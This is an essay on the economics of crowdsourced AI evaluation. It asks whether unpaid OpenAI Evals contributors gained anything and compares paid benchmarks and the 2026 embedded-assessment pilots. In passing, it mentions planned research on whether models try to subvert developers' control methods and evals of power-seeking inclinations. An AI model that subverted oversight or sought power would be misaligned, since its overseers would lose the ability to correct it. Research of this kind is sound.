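OpenAI did not pay contributors for their evals, and there is no documented case of an eval leading to a job. At most, it offered them early access to GPT-4, which they still had to pay for. The exchange was good for some, but contributors took on nearly all the risk.

### "All unpaid work"

The criticism began on launch day, when Wiggers (2023) wrote in *With Evals, OpenAI hopes to crowdsource AI model testing*, an article for the news site TechCrunch, "It's all unpaid work, very unfortunately." The article then mentions GPT-4 access as OpenAI's incentive. gHacks also thought it unfortunate that contributors would not be paid, but expected both sides to gain because OpenAI would improve its product and customers would get better features.

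Wiggers noted that others had crowdsourced tests before. In 2017, a University of Maryland laboratory launched Break It, Build It, where researchers submitted models and users tried to devise examples that defeated them. Meta ran a similar platform called Dynabench. Asking the public to break a model was therefore an established research method, and OpenAI applied it to a product it was selling.

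OpenAI's terms support the criticism better than the article does. Besides accepting the MIT license, contributors agreed that OpenAI could use their data to improve its services. This added little legally to such a permissive license, but it gave contributors notice of how OpenAI might use their work. Wiggers mentioned that OpenAI had recently said it would stop training on customers' data by default. A company could therefore send a prompt through the API and expect OpenAI not to train on it, but a contributor who put the same prompt in an eval had no such assurance.

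OpenAI had a reason not to train directly on the evals, because training a model on the answers makes the test useless. But the company could still collect similar training data wherever an eval exposed a weakness, and the contributor would have no claim to a share of the benefit.

OpenAI gave contributors nothing for evals it rejected. On a plain reading of the form that hbVLMedia received, they had still licensed those evals, because they agreed to license "my submission" whether or not OpenAI accepted it.

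The license also limited OpenAI's advantage. None of the published terms gave OpenAI exclusive use of an eval, so contributors could use their evals elsewhere, and competitors could run them on rival models. Still, OpenAI had the most to gain, because only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4.

### The wider argument about free labor

*Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, a 2024 workshop paper by sarin and Bao, criticizes AI companies and researchers for presenting crowdsourced testing as a way to make AI development democratic. It cites OpenAI's bug bounty program but does not mention OpenAI Evals. Most of its examples are systems where people rate or rank replies, such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for one of two answers from anonymous models.

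One of their objections is that these systems collect only narrow kinds of feedback, in forms that companies can easily use. Contributors can vote but can't deliberate with one another or dissent. This applies only partly to Evals, where contributors chose their own subjects and ggendro spent three days discussing the wording of a prompt with a reviewer. Contributors could also talk to each other on GitHub, and sarin and Bao themselves cite open source as a movement built on discussion. But OpenAI decided what counted as a contribution. A person could submit 15 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not an argument that OpenAI shouldn't sell GPT-4 for some purpose.

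Their other objection is that companies appeal to the social good while capturing the value of free labor, and that contributors get little control over how models use their data. This fits Evals more closely. In a launch-day post quoted by TechBriefly, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was releasing the software "to allow anyone to help improve our models". In the submission form, OpenAI suggested that people might be "excited to contribute to OpenAI's mission". Contributors had no say in what OpenAI did with the improved models.

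The two objections conflict, as sarin and Bao acknowledge, because giving people richer ways to take part also takes more of their unpaid time. Writing an eval gives a contributor more influence than voting on Chatbot Arena, but it can take days rather than a minute or two. In sarin and Bao's view, the exploitation can lessen only if contributors gain real power over how companies build and deploy models, but they admit that they could not offer very concrete suggestions for achieving this.

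### Who bore the risk?

One reply to the criticism is that nobody had to take part. People who disliked the terms could stay on the waitlist, and contributors could read the license and see that nothing was guaranteed before they submitted anything.

However, OpenAI put its fullest warnings in the form, which contributors usually saw only after doing the work. Someone who had read only the README could write an entire eval before learning that a merge did not guarantee access.

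A better defense is that OpenAI could not serve everyone at launch. It had to choose who got GPT-4 first, and rewarding useful work is at least as fair as going by sign-up order. But the reward also cost OpenAI very little, since each contributor it let in became a paying customer as well as supplying an eval.

OpenAI did have to test and review submissions, including poor ones, but it could close a bad pull request and lose little. Contributors did all the work without knowing whether their eval met OpenAI's main requirement, that GPT-4 fail it. They also didn't know how long early access would last, which OpenAI decided.

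A rough calculation shows how much the timing mattered. Suppose that an eval takes ten hours to write, its author values that time at $30 an hour, and OpenAI accepts half of such evals and gives every accepted author access. Each grant of access then costs, on average,

10 × $30 ÷ 0.5 = $600 of contributors' time.

If access came three days after the merge, a contributor whose eval was merged on 27 March 2023 would have had GPT-4 for 98 days before OpenAI opened it to existing customers on 6 July. Early access would have to be worth about $6 a day to justify the effort. For an eval merged on 7 June, the contributor would have had only 26 days of early access, which would have to be worth $23 a day. It might be worth that much to a company waiting to launch a product, but probably not to most hobbyists. The inputs are guesses, and a slower writer or a lower acceptance rate would raise both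 daily values.

The June contributors could not have made this calculation because they did not know the July date. hbVLMedia, whose first draft had only eight questions, still did fairly well. A month's head start may have been worth an afternoon's work on an eval, but someone who carefully checked hundreds of answers and then waited until July, or was rejected, had much more reason to feel exploited.

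### Prizes, authorship and pay

BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark from 2022, took open submissions before OpenAI Evals did. It had more than 200 tasks when *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) described it. Anyone could submit a task, and reviewers judged it on ten criteria. The organizers accepted small tasks so that experts could contribute without labeling large amounts of data.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions, had a $500,000 prize pool for contributors, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed.

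Most accepted questions still earned no money. The organizers published 2,500 questions and awarded at most 550 prizes, so at least 1,950 won nothing. About 13,000 questions had passed the check against AI models and gone on to human review. The prize pool averages about $38 for each of those, which is poor pay for a professor or graduate student. Co-authorship was probably the more dependable reward.

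The organizers removed one of the risks that OpenAI had left with its contributors. They ran each question on several leading models before submission, so people found out immediately whether it was hard enough. That is much better than writing 100 samples and waiting for OpenAI to test them. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, most of which failed this check.

OpenAI later paid experts to write tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals. OpenAI required the experts to have at least four years' experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those it recruited averaged 14 years' experience.

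Patwardhan and colleagues say the experts were "well compensated" but don't give a rate. OpenAI says in its sign-up form for future rounds, *Contribute to real-world knowledge work*, that a vendor is looking for experts, but does not mention pay. The research organization Epoch AI could not find out what GDPval's task writers earned. It did report on pay for the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects, whose creators paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old work sample. That is a modest sum, but the freelancers had already been paid once for the work.

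OpenAI probably paid for GDPval and not for Evals because the two projects needed different people. Anyone who noticed GPT-4 making a mistake could write an eval, and OpenAI received more submissions than it could accept. It could not expect thousands of experienced lawyers, nurses and engineers to volunteer for tasks that take seven hours on average. *Evaluation Data Leverage*, an essay on the bargaining power of people who supply data, argues that experts could use this need to negotiate with AI companies. It roughly estimates that paying people to write research reports on 700,000 subjects, for comparison with AI's reports, would cost $700 million, at five hours per report and $200 an hour. If the experts in a field organized and refused to do such work, companies would struggle to measure how well AI performed in that field. The people who wrote evals in 2023 had no such power, because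 they acted individually and OpenAI could easily replace them.

Paying people did not settle whether they had the right to share their data. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (January 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the data company Handshake AI to have contractors upload real work from current or previous jobs. Evals contributors had to confirm that they had the right to share what they submitted, which is much harder to do for a report written for an employer than for a puzzle invented for the purpose.

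### How evaluators get access in 2026

In 2023, some outsiders could try GPT-4 early without writing an eval. OpenAI says that since GPT-4's launch it has worked with organizations that specialize in evaluation to support independent testing of unfinished models. It later extended this approach to assessments from inside the company. On 16 November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations whose staff would assess its models and safeguards.

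Each organization negotiated its own terms. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert developers' methods of controlling them. Transluce, a nonprofit, describes a six-week visit in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions of non-public information and does not allow Transluce to publish results on internal-only models.

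OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce either, and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. This differs from the free labor that Wiggers complained about because Transluce chose not to accept payment. An evaluator that takes money from the company it is assessing may be reluctant to criticize it. A volunteer who writes questions about Icelandic grammar has no comparable reason to turn down a fee.

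Critics of the new arrangement are more concerned about access than money. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

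These evaluators can see far more than any 2023 contributor could, including training data and records of how models behaved during development. They also work for established organizations that can negotiate with OpenAI and publicly report what it refused. An individual with a good set of test questions has no obvious way to join the program.

### Did an eval help anyone's career?

The contributors who explained their interest in Evals mostly wanted to use GPT-4. Neither Teramoto nor Sal, for example, mentioned wanting to work in AI evaluation.

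Other people did see eval-writing as career preparation. *Join an LLM Evaluations Working Group (OpenAI + EA Czechia)* advertised a group for people in the Czech Republic or elsewhere in Europe who wanted to write evals for language models. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The group planned to work on detecting manipulation and on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It also encouraged members to attend a benchmark-writing event in Prague. The listing's labels included "Skill-Building & Building Career Capital" and testing one's fit for a career. The group promised experience but no job, and OpenAI's role, if it had any beyond appearing in the name, is unclear from the listing.

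The practice could be useful. In reviews like hbVLMedia's, beginners got feedback on test design that they might otherwise have paid for, but they did not get GPT-4's score on the finished eval.

People interested in AI safety could also have used the repository to bring existing research to OpenAI's attention. After the launch, someone in an online discussion proposed submitting the main safety benchmarks, including ETHICS (a test of moral judgment), a test of whether models are helpful, honest and harmless, and a collection of "model-written" evals on risks from advanced AI. There is no sign that anyone acted on the proposal.

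Some of those tests would have been awkward to submit. Many of the model-written evals test a model's inclinations, such as whether it would seek more power, so GPT-4 could give a worrying answer without failing a task. ETHICS fit better because it has expected answers, though GPT-4 might have scored too high for OpenAI to accept it.

A merged eval left a public record. GitHub marks hbVLMedia as a "Contributor" on the pull request, and employers can read the questions, the reviewer's objections and the final approval. They can learn more from this than from a line on a résumé, including whether the first draft was poor. Many contributors had usernames that do not identify them, so they would have to tell an employer which account was theirs. Humanity's Last Exam lists its contributors by name in a research paper. OpenAI paid the experts who worked on GDPval, but it removed information that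 could identify them from the tasks it published, so they cannot easily show anyone their work.

No contributor is known to have said publicly that a merged eval led to a job, a contract or a research position. There is also no evidence that OpenAI recruited its reviewers from the contributors. The username usama-openai suggests a connection with the company but doesn't show how it began.

OpenAI did hire evaluation specialists by another route. McKay reported in *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* that the co-founders of Context.ai, a startup that made evaluation and analytics tools, were joining OpenAI to work on evaluations. They had built a company in the field and raised $3.5 million, a much stronger qualification than one accepted pull request.

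OpenAI also did not present Evals as a step toward paid work. In the FAQ for its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who look for dangerous flaws in its models, OpenAI mentions the repository as another way to contribute to AI safety. The qualities it lists for members include relevant expertise and a passion for safety, but it does not list experience writing evals.

Contributing an eval may have led to a job for someone, even though no such hire is known. People rarely announce which small project got them an interview, and with up to 447 committers, some may well work in AI evaluation now. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much the eval helped, because people who test language models unpaid in their free time are more likely than most to enter the field anyway.
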